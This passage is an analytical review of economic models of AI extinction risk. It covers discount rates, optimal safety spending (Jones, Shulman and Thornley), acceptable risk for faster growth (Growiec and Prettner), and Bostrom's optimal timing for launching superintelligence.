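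Thorstad then tries two assumptions more favorable to the view he criticizes. First, suppose each century is better than the last, so that the hundredth from now is a hundred times as valuable as this one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth half as much as the present century if the risk is 20% per century, and fifty times as much if it is 0.2%. Second, suppose value doesn't grow, but the project cuts the risk by a tenth in every future century as well as this one. At 20% risk per century, the project is then worth five-ninths as much as the present century. At least for people who think the risk is high, neither change gives the enormous values that many advocates of reducing existential risk have in mind.

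Reducing extinction risk is worth much more if we are in a "time of perils", a period of high risk followed by lasting safety. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth as much as 16 centuries of human survival. That value drops to 2.8 centuries if the period of high risk lasts ten centuries, and to 0.1 if it lasts fifty. *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the argument, compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should do a great deal to survive, since a long life probably follows. The second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

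Thorstad doubts that humanity is in the first person's position. People who think the risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and future technology will be more powerful still. He finds few details about how humanity would grow wiser, as some hope, or why this would cut the risk so much. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at one in 10,000 this century, compared with one in six for total existential risk. A few colonists on Mars would probably not stop a hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

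Economists have proposed another answer, in which societies spend more on safety as they grow richer. Thorstad objected that an early version of this theory had consumption driving the risk, whereas the worst dangers come from technology, and that it assumed societies would choose the best policy. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) revises the model so that technology raises the hazard directly and a planner can lower it by giving up consumption. A poor society accepts the danger because it needs the consumption more. As it grows richer, extra consumption adds less to welfare and survival is worth more, so it gives up a growing share of its potential consumption for safety. The hazard therefore rises and then falls. If η, the rate at which extra consumption loses its value, is above 1, the hazard falls fast enough for humanity to have some chance of never destroying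 itself. In the paper's illustration, with a 2% discount rate and a hazard of about 0.1% today, that chance is about 65%.

This answers the objection about technology, but not the one about policy. The model shows that even a fairly impatient society could afford lasting safety, but countries may still not pay for it. Safety from extinction benefits every country, so each has a reason to leave the cost to others, and there is no planner to make them pay.

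The danger from AI may come mostly from a single transition. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, distinguishes risks that persist as long as people are exposed to them, such as asteroids, from risks that humanity faces only once. If the first superintelligent AI had a 20% chance of killing everyone, and survivors faced little danger afterwards, humanity would have an 80% chance of a long future. If the 20% risk instead recurred every century, the chance of surviving ten centuries would be only 11%. The reply accepts that some risk might remain after the transition. Nuclear weapons are a discouraging precedent, since their invention was also a transition and the danger from them has lasted eighty years.

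Nobody knows which of these patterns is right, and that uncertainty raises the value of prevention. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the 1% yearly hazard in the table is permanent and a 5% chance that it falls to 0.01% after ten years. Without pure time preference, the average value of the programme is about 0.55 years, more than five times its value if the danger were certain to last. The reply gives 5% or 10% as a reasonable chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, though its author admits, in response to a reader's question, that the figure is a subjective judgement. In the comments on a forum version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one reader objected that permanently high risk would also be surprising, given how long humanity has lasted. Another replied that a short danger followed by very low risk is only one of many possible patterns.

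Thorstad's arithmetic is correct, and it shows how much the value of preventing extinction depends on what happens after the dangerous period. His reasons for expecting the danger to last are weakest for AI. He notes that advanced AI might end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of one body able to manage other risks, but leaves this out as too large a subject for his paper. Anyone deciding how much to spend on AI safety needs to consider this possibility, because in the table it accounts for most of the programme's value even at a probability of 5%.

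### When the project changes the hazard

In Thorstad's models, a project can change the hazard, and only the later risks it doesn't affect stay constant. An analyst who adds today's hazard to the discount rate holds all of it constant, so Beard and Kaczmarek allow only background risk in that rate.

*Endogenous Discounting and Climate Policy* (Tsur and Zemel, 2008) examined this problem in a model economy where greenhouse gases raise the yearly chance of an abrupt climate catastrophe. The hazard adds to the discount rate, which seems to weaken the case for cutting emissions early. But emissions determine the hazard, so climate policy also changes the discount rate. Households and firms know the hazard and consider it when they save, but each treats it as fixed because its own emissions barely affect it. Without regulation, fossil fuel use rises to the highest profitable level and stays there.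 A planner who accounts for how emissions affect the hazard instead stops emissions completely after a finite time, and the danger eventually disappears.

A simple case shows the size of the error. Suppose an AI safety programme would permanently lower the extinction hazard from 1% a year to 0.5%. The value of the future rises from 100 years of welfare to 200, so the programme is worth 100 years of welfare. An analyst who keeps the hazard at 1% in the discount rate, and does not count the lower risk as a benefit, finds that the programme is worth nothing.

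A more careful analyst counts the programme's benefit but doesn't change the discount rate. Each year the programme lowers the chance of extinction by 0.5 percentage points, and the future it protects is worth 100 years of welfare, so the yearly gain is half a year. Discounting those gains at a fixed 1% gives a total of 50 years, which is half the right answer because the programme also makes people more likely to be alive to receive the later gains. Weighting the same yearly gains by the new chance of survival, which falls by 0.5% a year, gives the correct total of 100 years.

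An analyst can also count the same risk twice. Suppose she multiplies a benefit thirty years away by the chance that humanity survives until then, which is 74% if the yearly risk of extinction is 1%. If her discount rate already includes that 1%, discounting applies the risk again and cuts the benefit to about 55% of its value. For a benefit a century away, the weight falls from 37% to 13%. The mistake is easy to make with an official discount rate that includes an allowance for catastrophe, as Britain's does.

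Trammell and Aschenbrenner avoid both errors by separating the risks that policy can change from those it can't. Their discount rate combines pure time preference with unavoidable natural risks, and they cite research that puts these natural risks below one in 870,000 a year. The changeable risks go into a separate probability of surviving to each date, which the model recalculates for every policy.

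The survival probability used to value an AI safety programme should likewise include any AI risk that remains after the programme, because preventing extinction in 2030 does not help people in 2050 if another AI system kills everyone in 2040. Including that later risk is not double counting, because the programme removed a different risk.

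## How much should society spend now to lower AI risk, at different discount rates?

Extinction would kill everyone now alive, so the case for preventing it doesn't have to rest on future generations. Jones asks how much people should pay to protect only themselves. Each person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year when spread over twenty years. But that is the value of removing the whole risk, which nobody knows how to do, so Jones models safety spending that removes only part of it.

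Jones wrote the paper at Stanford, and it later became a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI*. By September 2026 he was on leave from Stanford and working at Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. The economist Justin Wolfers disclosed this in his newsletter, Platypus Economics, and noted that the paper came before the move.

### The choice between consumption and safety

In the model, a typical person divides an income y between consumption and safety spending, x. At the end of a period of some years there is a single moment of danger, when everyone dies with probability p(x). More spending makes p smaller. Survivors go on to enjoy the rest of their lives, which bring welfare V, and a discount factor β sets the weight of that welfare today. The person chooses x to maximise

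u(y − x) + (1 − p(x))βV

At the best choice,

u′(y − x) = −p′(x)βV

The left side is the welfare lost by consuming one unit less now. The right side is the amount by which spending that unit on AI safety lowers the probability of death, multiplied by the discounted value of staying alive. Spending more is worthwhile as long as the right side is larger.

Jones divides the risk into a part that money can remove and a part that it can't:

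p(x) = (1 − φ)p₀ + φp₀e^(−αx)

Here p₀ is the risk without spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α measures how well the spending works. His baseline assumptions follow.

| Assumption | Baseline value |
|---|---|
| Risk of extinction without spending | 1%, faced once, after ten years |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | Half |
| Effect of spending one full year's GDP | Removes half of that half, so the risk falls from 1% to 0.75% |
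| Value of an average American's remaining life | $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption |
| Rate at which extra consumption loses value (η) | 2 |
| Discount factor | 0.99 a year |
| Weight on future generations | None |

An average American of forty, with forty years left, will have only thirty left when the danger arrives, so Jones reduces the 180 to 135. Spending a share s of GDP for ten years uses up 10s years of GDP, and each year of GDP halves the removable risk, which makes α equal to 10 × ln 2, or 6.93. With η at 2, giving up a share s of income also lowers the value of life, measured in consumption, by a factor of (1 − s)², because people who have less to live on can spare less for safety. Putting all this into the condition above gives the paper's equation (6):

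e^(6.93s) = 6.93 × 0.005 × 135 × β(1 − s)² = 4.68β(1 − s)²

The 0.005 is the half of the 1% risk that spending can remove. The left side rises with s because each additional dollar removes less risk than the last. Over ten years β is 0.99^10, or 0.904, and the two sides are equal, at about 3.0, when s is 0.158. The best policy in the published model is therefore to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

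Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Danger comes after 5 years | 16.9% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
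| Modest concern for future people | 29.5% |

If spending reduces risk more effectively than in the baseline, the best budget is smaller because less money is needed. The last row also counts future people, assuming that there are only as many of them as people alive today and that each of their lives is worth twice the remaining life of an average adult now.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn values for the uncertain assumptions, including a risk between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with no spending fell to 13%. His stated conclusions are more cautious than these averages. In slides from August 2025, Jones called it straightforward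 to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he argued for at least 1% of GDP, more than $310 billion a year.

### A mismatch between years and decades

The baseline result fails a simple cost-benefit check. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs each American about $134,000 and lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point. That averages $40 million per life saved, four times the $10 million at which the model values a life.

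The first dollars spent are the most effective, but on the baseline assumptions they too cost more than they are worth. Spending 1% of one year's GDP costs $850 per person and lowers the risk by about 0.0035 percentage points, which is worth roughly $350 per person even before discounting.

The equation goes wrong because it measures the two sides of the bargain in different units. One unit of income in the model covers the whole ten-year period, which is how Jones scales the effect of spending. But the value of life enters as 135 *years* of consumption, when it should enter as 13.5 decades. Correcting this divides the right side by ten:

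e^(6.93s) = 0.468β(1 − s)²

When s is zero, the left side is 1 and the right side is at most 0.468. The right side falls as s rises, so spending nothing is best at any discount rate, including zero.

AI safety can still be a good use of money. The risk multiplies the same term as the value of life, so a tenfold larger risk offsets the correction exactly. Jones's 15.8% is right for someone who puts the risk at 10%, and his 8.3% is right for someone who puts it at 5%. Many people believe the risk is that high. In the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, in a post reproduced in Smith's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026). With the correction, a 1% risk no longer justifies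 enormous spending by people who care only about themselves, unless safety work is much more effective than Jones's baseline assumes.

### Changing the discount rate

Jones keeps the discount factor at 0.99 a year throughout. The table below is a recalculation, not a result from his paper. It replaces β with 1/(1 + r)^10, holds the value of remaining life fixed, and solves for s again. At 3%, β is 0.744, so the right side of the published equation becomes 3.48(1 − s)², and both sides equal about 2.6 when s is 0.137. The last two columns use the corrected equation.

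| Discount rate | Weight of a benefit in ten years | Published equation, 1% risk | Corrected, 5% risk | Corrected, 1% risk, modest concern for future people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (Jones) | 0.90 | 15.8% | 8.3% | 4.9% |
| 1.5% | 0.86 | 15.3% | 7.8% | 4.4% |
| 3% | 0.74 | 13.7% | 6.2% | 2.7% |
| 7% | 0.51 | 9.6% | 1.9% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spending stops above | | 16.7% | 8.9% | 5.5% |

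The published column also gives the corrected answers for a 10% risk. Someone who believes the risk is that large should therefore favor heavy spending at any discount rate that governments commonly use, and the best budgets at 1.5% and 3% differ by less than two percentage points of GDP. The rate matters more when the case for spending is weaker. With a 1% risk and modest concern for future people, moving from 1.5% to 3% cuts the best budget by well over a third, and at 7% it is zero.

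In this model, raising the discount rate has the same effect as lowering the estimated risk, because β and the risk are multiplied together. Raising the rate from 1% to 7%, for example, is equivalent to lowering the risk from 1% to 0.56%. The corrected equation also gives the smallest risk that would justify any spending by people who ignore future generations. That risk is 2.5% at a discount rate of 1.5%, 2.9% at 3%, 4.2% at 7% and 13% at 20%. Moving from a 1.5% to a 3% discount rate therefore changes the threshold by far less than informed people's estimates of the risk differ.

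The discount rate matters more when the danger is further away. If the danger is twenty years away instead of ten, the published equation gives spending of 7.8% of GDP at a 3% discount rate, 3.0% at a 7% rate, and nothing at rates above 9.6%.

Holding the value of remaining life fixed favours spending when discount rates are high. This is reasonable if the $10 million reflects what people pay for safety, because those payments already include how people discount their own later years. A planner who discounted those years again at the planner's own rate would value them less. If the thirty years are equally good and the $10 million reflects Jones's 1% rate, spending in the published column falls to about 11% of GDP at a 3% discount rate and about 2% at 7%, and reaches zero at around 8%.

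### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley also argue for spending more, but without modelling the optimal budget. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, they ask whether one particular programme would pass the cost-benefit test that US agencies already apply to road safety or clean air. Like Jones, they give no weight to the distant future.

A global catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Toby Ord's estimates for the coming century are 10% for existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together, these imply a risk of about 17% for the century, or 1.85% for a decade if the risk is constant. Since such an event would kill at least five people in nine, each American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

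The programme would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, including a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater, and up to $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance. Shulman and Thornley assume that the whole programme would lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points and save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure in the official range they use, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They then discount this value at 7% for ten years, as if the government paid every cost at the start and every benefit arrived at the end, and get $646 billion. Americans already alive would receive about $517 billion of it.

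Those assumptions are deliberately conservative. Under the preferred assumptions (a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is about $8 trillion, more than twenty times the cost. Little of that increase comes from lowering the discount rate from 7% to 3%, which raises the benefit by 46%, whereas the larger cut in risk multiplies it by five. The benefit exceeds the cost at any discount rate below about 12% under the conservative assumptions, and below about 39% under the preferred ones.

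By the same method, the AI part of the spending would have to reduce risk only slightly to break even. Suppose the government spends $10 billion on AI safety at the start of the decade, values a life at $7 million and counts only American deaths. The spending breaks even if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by one in 95,000 at a 3% discount rate, one in 65,000 at 7%, or one in 21,000 at 20%. Anyone who thinks the danger is real and that $10 billion of research would help at all will probably accept that it would achieve even the one-in-21,000 reduction.

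People who give great weight to future generations would want to go further. Shulman and Thornley think a government acting on that view would have to make demands that voters would reject, such as paying researchers to avoid slightly risky technologies, or keeping trained communities in permanent isolation so that they could rebuild civilisation. They also expect the extra spending to add little safety, partly because precautions overlap. If two measures would each halve a 1% risk on their own, the first removes half a percentage point and the second removes only a quarter of a point. Some goods, such as refuges, do little for people alive now, and Shulman and Thornley would base spending on these on what citizens are willing to pay out of concern for future generations. At $5 a year per American, that would be $1.65 billion a year.

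This is a good argument for a government to spend its first tens of billions of dollars on lowering AI risk, but a much weaker one for spending hundreds of billions a year, because the best projects get funded first and each further dollar reduces risk by less.

### How much risk does a dollar remove?

Both arguments depend on how much spending lowers risk, which is a guess in both cases. Jones assumes that a full year of GDP lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, a figure that comes from setting two unknown shares at one half. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to accept that their programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand worlds like this one. On Jones's assumptions, $400 billion would lower the risk by about 0.0045 percentage points, less than a twentieth of the reduction Shulman and Thornley expect. That gap is large even considering that their package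 covers three dangers and Jones's spending only one. By comparison, replacing a 3% discount rate with 7% changes the value of a benefit ten years away by only a factor of 1.5.

The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* claims that spending should be over a thousand times higher (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten). One commenter complained of the same gap, asking what the estimate assumed about risk reduction per dollar, and added that many people working on AI risk accuse each other of making it worse. If some safety work does raise the risk, for example by helping companies build more capable systems, then spending may not meet even a break-even point of one in 65,000.

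Jones handles this uncertainty with simulations in which spending a year's GDP could remove anywhere from none to nearly all of the removable risk. That is reasonable when nobody knows the true figure, but the units problem affects the simulations too, and correcting it would greatly increase the share of runs in which no spending is worthwhile. A break-even calculation handles the uncertainty better because it requires only a judgement about whether the effectiveness of safety work exceeds a stated threshold, not an estimate of how effective it is.

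How much society should spend now also depends on how much money can be put to use. Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic AI risk at under $100 million a year, but that figure rests on an estimate for 2020 and is surely too low now. Jones's 1% of GDP would be more than 3,000 times as much, which no research field could absorb quickly. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, also finds it unclear what the investment would consist of. He observes that the costs were well defined during Covid, whereas most proposals for reducing AI risk would also change how fast AI develops, which Jones's model takes as given.

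Spending to lower AI risk can take the form of forgone output as well as research grants. Jones's comparison with Covid counts forgone output, since the 4% of GDP that the United States "spent" on the pandemic was mostly economic activity that stopped. (He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.) His slides list slowing down and concentrating on narrow AI, such as systems for medical research, among the possible strategies. In *I think we will be ok*, the economist Joshua Gans argues that a drastic slowdown is the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI, and that it won't happen because AI is worth too much.

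One option between a grant programme and a drastic slowdown is to give safety research more computing power, which would use large resources without requiring hundreds of thousands of new researchers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among making its systems more capable, making them safer and serving customers. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on lowers the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 14%, or from 75% to 51% if the danger is greater. These results depend on an assumed relationship between computing power and safety, so they can't show that the research would work.

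Society has the resources to spend Jones's $100 billion. The Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) quotes Goldman Sachs forecasts that AI investment will be 1.8% of US GDP in 2026 and 2.8% in 2028. The $100 billion would be a little under a fifth of the 2026 figure.

In a follow-up column, Platypus Economics' *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, Wolfers describes that investment as a year or two of economic growth. He accepts that safety rules might cause investors to lose trillions, because both the dangers and the benefits of advanced AI are so much larger. This shows why a loss of trillions should not rule out a policy, but whether a particular policy is worth that much still depends on how much risk it removes.

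### Is $10 million the right value for a life?

Jones applies the value of a statistical life to a 1% risk, about a hundred times larger than the risks economists usually infer it from. His equation partly allows for this. When spending (s) is 15.8% of GDP, the factor (1 − s)² reduces the value of life by 29%, because people have less left to consume. Shulman and Thornley's programme mostly avoids this extrapolation, since it would lower each American's risk by about one in 1,800 and cost around $1,200 per person over the decade.

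*Existential AI risk* (Chevalier 2025), a published comment on Jones's paper, examines what the United States actually spends to prevent an extinction-level disaster, using asteroids as the example. Chevalier estimates that about $3 billion of spending lowered the chance that an asteroid destroys the country within ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. With 340 million people at risk, that is around $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the value Jones uses for a life ten years from now. Public indifference does not explain the low spending, because only 9% of American adults opposed asteroid defence by NASA in a 2023 Pew survey.

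Wolfers's account of car safety suggests a reply to Chevalier's inference from the asteroid figures. Airbags cost Americans about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives, or $1.2 million per life. They are a bargain because a life is worth more than that, and deflecting asteroids may be a bargain too. Chevalier's inference assumes, as she says, that further spending would have worked equally well. She also accepts that Jones may be right about what society ought to spend, and offers the asteroid figures as evidence of what it will spend.

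If the value of a life really were $0.75 million, the discount rate could determine whether Shulman and Thornley's programme goes ahead. The programme would cost $400 billion. Using their preferred estimate of its effectiveness, the benefit would be about $510 billion at a 3% rate and $350 billion at 7%.

Chevalier and Lashkari also ask whether extinction is as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. A person who cares only about surviving has no reason to treat the two differently, and most views that value future generations make extinction worse than the sum. Someone could hold that extinction is less bad, perhaps because nobody would be left to grieve. The low spending on asteroids is consistent with that view, but Chevalier notes that the public may also find tiny probabilities hard to judge. That difficulty seems greater for AI, where even experts' probabilities are subjective.

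### Who pays

"Society" in these calculations is one decision-maker who pays all the costs and receives all the benefits. Chevalier suggests reading it as a national government, but each government has a reason to leave the cost to others. This incentive is weaker for airbags and vaccines, which mostly protect the people who pay for them. She finds almost no meaningful spending on asteroid defence outside the United States and Europe. AI adds another problem, because if one country restrains its developers, others may speed up to collect the profits.

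Agreements to share costs would therefore change which projects are worthwhile, even if every country used the same discount rate. Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over a decade. On their harsh assumptions, the benefit to Americans is $646 billion, so the United States should not pay for it alone. If a group of countries split the cost, each could gain more than it paid.

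## Does impatience favour building advanced AI sooner or later?

The models of safety spending above take the arrival date of advanced AI as given. Delaying it can also improve safety by giving researchers more time, but it postpones any benefits of the technology. The discount rate affects how much weight both of these effects receive, and it can favour either building sooner or waiting.

Suppose that launching an advanced AI today carries a 20% risk of extinction, and that ten more years of safety work would halve that risk. Suppose also that success would improve life so much that the years before it hardly count. Launching now is worth 80% of a certain, immediate success. Waiting offers a 90% chance of the same success ten years later, which is worth 81% at a discount rate of 1% and 67% at 3%. Waiting is better only at rates below about 1.2%, so impatience favours an early launch.

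In a second case, the 20% risk is also immediate, but success only doubles people's welfare, and does so thirty years after the launch. The alternative is never to launch. At a 3% discount rate, the later improvement adds 41% to the value of the future, enough to justify a 20% chance of losing everything. At 7% it adds only 13%, which is not enough. Launching is worthwhile only at rates below 4.7%. Impatience therefore favours holding back in this case, because people would be risking their present lives for a gain that comes much later.

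The discount rates in this section apply directly to welfare, because the models account for rising incomes separately. They are therefore comparable with rates of pure time preference, but not with a government's 3% discount rate, which includes an allowance for rising incomes.

### Trading extinction risk for faster growth

Before his work on safety budgets, Jones (2024) wrote *The A.I. Dilemma*, about how much extinction risk is worth taking for faster economic growth. In his simplest example, AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction in each year that it runs. Society can switch it off at any time and keep the income it has reached. It should do so when another year of growth adds only as much welfare as the risk takes away:

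g × c × u′(c) = M × u(c)

Here g is growth, c is consumption, u′(c) is the extra welfare from one more unit of consumption, and M is the extinction hazard. Dividing both sides by M × c × u′(c) leaves the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, on one side and g/M, which is 10 with these numbers, on the other. Jones puts the value of a year of life today at about six years of consumption, so running the AI is worthwhile at first. That value rises as people grow richer, and they should stop running the AI when it reaches ten.

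How soon that happens depends on η, the rate at which extra consumption loses value. If η is 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold and there is a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. If η is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a cumulative risk of about 4%. This ninefold difference in running time matters because few people could say with confidence whether their own η is nearer 1 or 2.

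The discount rate plays no part in that example, but it matters when society takes a one-time risk in return for permanently faster growth. If p is the risk, the gamble is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × V(fast growth) > V(slow growth)

where V is the discounted welfare of the whole future. The table is a recalculation, not a result from Jones's paper. It keeps his value of life, raises growth from 2% to 10%, and gives the largest acceptable risk.

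| Discount rate on welfare | Largest acceptable risk, η = 1 | Largest acceptable risk, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 62% | 2.2% |
| 1.5% | 42% | 4.3% |
| 3% | 29% | 5.5% |
| 7% | 15% | 5.6% |
| 20% | 6% | 3.8% |

When η is 1, the advantage of faster growth keeps increasing for ever, so the most patient people value it most and accept the most risk. When η is 2, welfare has a ceiling that even the slow economy eventually approaches, so faster growth only brings the gains sooner. Acceptable risk is then highest for people with intermediate patience. Very patient people accept little risk because having the gains sooner matters little compared with losing the whole future, and very impatient people accept little because the gains take some years to build up.

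Higher income alone can't justify a large risk when η is 2. Even if AI made everyone infinitely rich on the day it arrived, the acceptable risk at a 3% discount rate would be under 9%.

Jones found that longer lives change this a great deal. An extra year of life is the same kind of good as the years that extinction would take, so it doesn't lose its value the way a second car does. Suppose AI doubled a person's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 80 but didn't raise their income. Someone who cared only about expected years would accept up to a 50% risk of immediate death. But most of the extra years are far off, so discounting reduces the acceptable risk, to 42% at a rate of 0.5%, 23% at 3% and 13% at 7%.

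### Why a similar model gives a limit of 0.28%

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner consider nearly the same gamble. People can stay in charge of an economy that grows at 1.75% a year, or let AI take over the important decisions, which could raise growth to 30%. The risk is that the AI is misaligned, with goals that conflict with human welfare, and kills everyone at once. With a 3% discount rate and an η of 1.5, the planner should accept this risk only if it is below 0.28%. (One passage misprints the figure as 0.0028%.) With an η of 1, the limit is 45%.

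Growiec and Prettner correctly attribute low limits like this to the ceiling on welfare when η is above 1, but the ceiling doesn't explain the gap between the two papers. Jones's model has one too, and with his value of life, an η of 2 still allows a risk of several per cent. The larger difference is how close to the ceiling people already are. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of a subsistence level, at which being alive is worth no more than being dead. Their published limits imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times that level. With an η of 1.5, people then already have 99.5% of the welfare that any amount of wealth could bring, so greater wealth from AI could add almost nothing.

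The next table shows what this implies for the value of a year of life. The last column gives each limit recalculated using Jones's figure of six years of consumption, with the same growth rates and 3% discount rate as in *The Economics of p(doom)*.

| η | Published limit | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Limit if that value is six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
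| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

A year of life worth 430 years of consumption would put the value of a statistical life in the hundreds of millions of dollars, far above estimates based on people's choices about safety. If people today consumed 50 times the subsistence level instead of 47,000 times, the limit would rise from 0.28% to about 9%. So 0.28% is a poor guide to how much risk society should take for faster growth, although even 9% is lower than many researchers' estimates of the danger.

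The other important difference is that Growiec and Prettner's planner does not count longer lives as a benefit. They accept that AI would be more attractive if it reduced other dangers, but point out that it might also increase them, for example by designing deadly pathogens.

The discount rate explains much less of the disagreement. With an η of 1.5 and 30% growth, their limit is 0.08% at a discount rate of 0.2%, 0.22% at 1%, and 0.28% at both 3% and 5%. They write that more patient people would accept a higher immediate risk. This is true of their results when η is 1 but mostly false when η is 1.5, for the reason given above about head starts.

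Impatience has a clearer effect when the danger comes after the benefits. Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that is certain to cause extinction eventually. With an η of 1.5 and 30% growth, building it is worthwhile only if humanity first survives for at least 613 years at a discount rate of 1%, 196 years at 3% or 118 years at 5%. They also consider an AI that starts out with good goals but can't be corrected if those goals later prove harmful. If this would cause extinction after fifty years, the planner should accept up to a 1.2% chance of it, more than four times the limit for immediate extinction, entirely because the loss is discounted for fifty years at 3%.

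### How long should people now alive wait?

The choice so far has been whether to build AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, if waiting makes it safer. He counts only people alive today. He compares them to patients with a fatal illness who are offered risky surgery, rather than to players of Russian roulette, because without superintelligence they will all die anyway.

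He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that a successful launch of superintelligence would lead to medicine that keeps everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. At that risk, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, and each year of life counted equally, launching would increase life expectancy at any extinction risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the extinction risk would have to be below 33%.

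Discounting reduces these limits sharply. With a yearly risk of death m₀ before the launch and m₁ after it, a constant discount rate ρ makes the largest acceptable risk

1 − (m₁ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ)

With Bostrom's numbers (m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400), this is 97% when the discount rate ρ is zero, 61% at 1.5%, 44% at 3% and 32% at 5%. Without discounting, a 1,400-year life expectancy is worth 35 times as much as a 40-year one, but at 3% only 1.8 times as much, since most of the extra years are centuries away.

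Now let safety work reduce the risk by a constant proportion each year. If the risk starts at p₀ and shrinks at a continuous rate s, the best time to launch in Bostrom's model is

t = (1/s) × ln[p₀(m₀ + ρ + s)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately, if the formula gives a negative number. People should wait for as long as another year of safety work saves more than they lose by possibly dying in the meantime. The discount rate appears only in the numerator, so raising it always means waiting longer. In this version a year of life before the launch is just as good as a year after it. Waiting therefore costs nothing except the chance of dying before the launch and missing the long life that follows, and discounting makes that long life less valuable.

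If life after the launch is also better, every year of waiting postpones the improvement, which impatient people object to. The table shows the best delay in four cases.

| Risk today and yearly progress | 0% | 1.5% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% risk, falling by a tenth a year | 8 months | 1.7 years | 2.6 years | 3.8 years |
| 50% risk, falling by a tenth a year | 9.4 years | 10.4 years | 11.3 years | 12.5 years |
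| 50% risk, falling by a hundredth a year | none | 3 years | 29 years | 56 years |
| 50% risk, falling by a tenth a year, and life afterwards twice as good | 9.2 years | 7.7 years | 6.7 years | 5.7 years |

All of these figures are Bostrom's except the 9.2 years, which follows from his equations. In the second row, the discount rate changes the best delay by about three years, while raising the initial risk from 20% to 50% adds almost nine years. The rate has a very large effect in the third row, where safety improves so slowly that waiting and launching immediately are about equally good. In the last row its effect reverses, and more impatient people should launch earlier.

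Bostrom thinks safety research will progress fastest just after AGI first becomes possible, when researchers can study the actual system. So in many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before wide deployment. He doesn't treat this as a policy recommendation, since a badly designed pause could push development into secret programmes, or let computing power build up, making progress dangerously fast when it resumed.

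Present bias could also make a pause permanent. Whenever the launch date arrived, the people in charge could decide to wait a little longer. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but never wants to do it right now. The launch could keep being delayed even if nobody had this bias, because the people in charge might always be healthy and middle-aged, with good reason to wait another decade. Older and sicker people would usually want an earlier launch.

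### Leaving out future people

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom finds that high risks are often worth taking, partly because his model counts extinction only as the early death of everyone now alive. One reader commenting on a forum version of the paper objected that an ethical view that ignores future people can't be a reasonable basis for public decisions. The reader argued that, on that view, any earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

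Bostrom answered that he doesn't hold this view himself, but that the interests of existing people may be one part of a more complicated ethical view, so their implications are worth knowing. He added that voters and governments care little about people who might live thousands of years from now. Another reader supported him by citing a survey whose participants, when asked directly, did not regard human extinction as uniquely bad. The critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction as long as everyone now alive is happy. The critic is right, so the model can show what existing people would gain or lose, but it can't settle when society should launch superintelligence.

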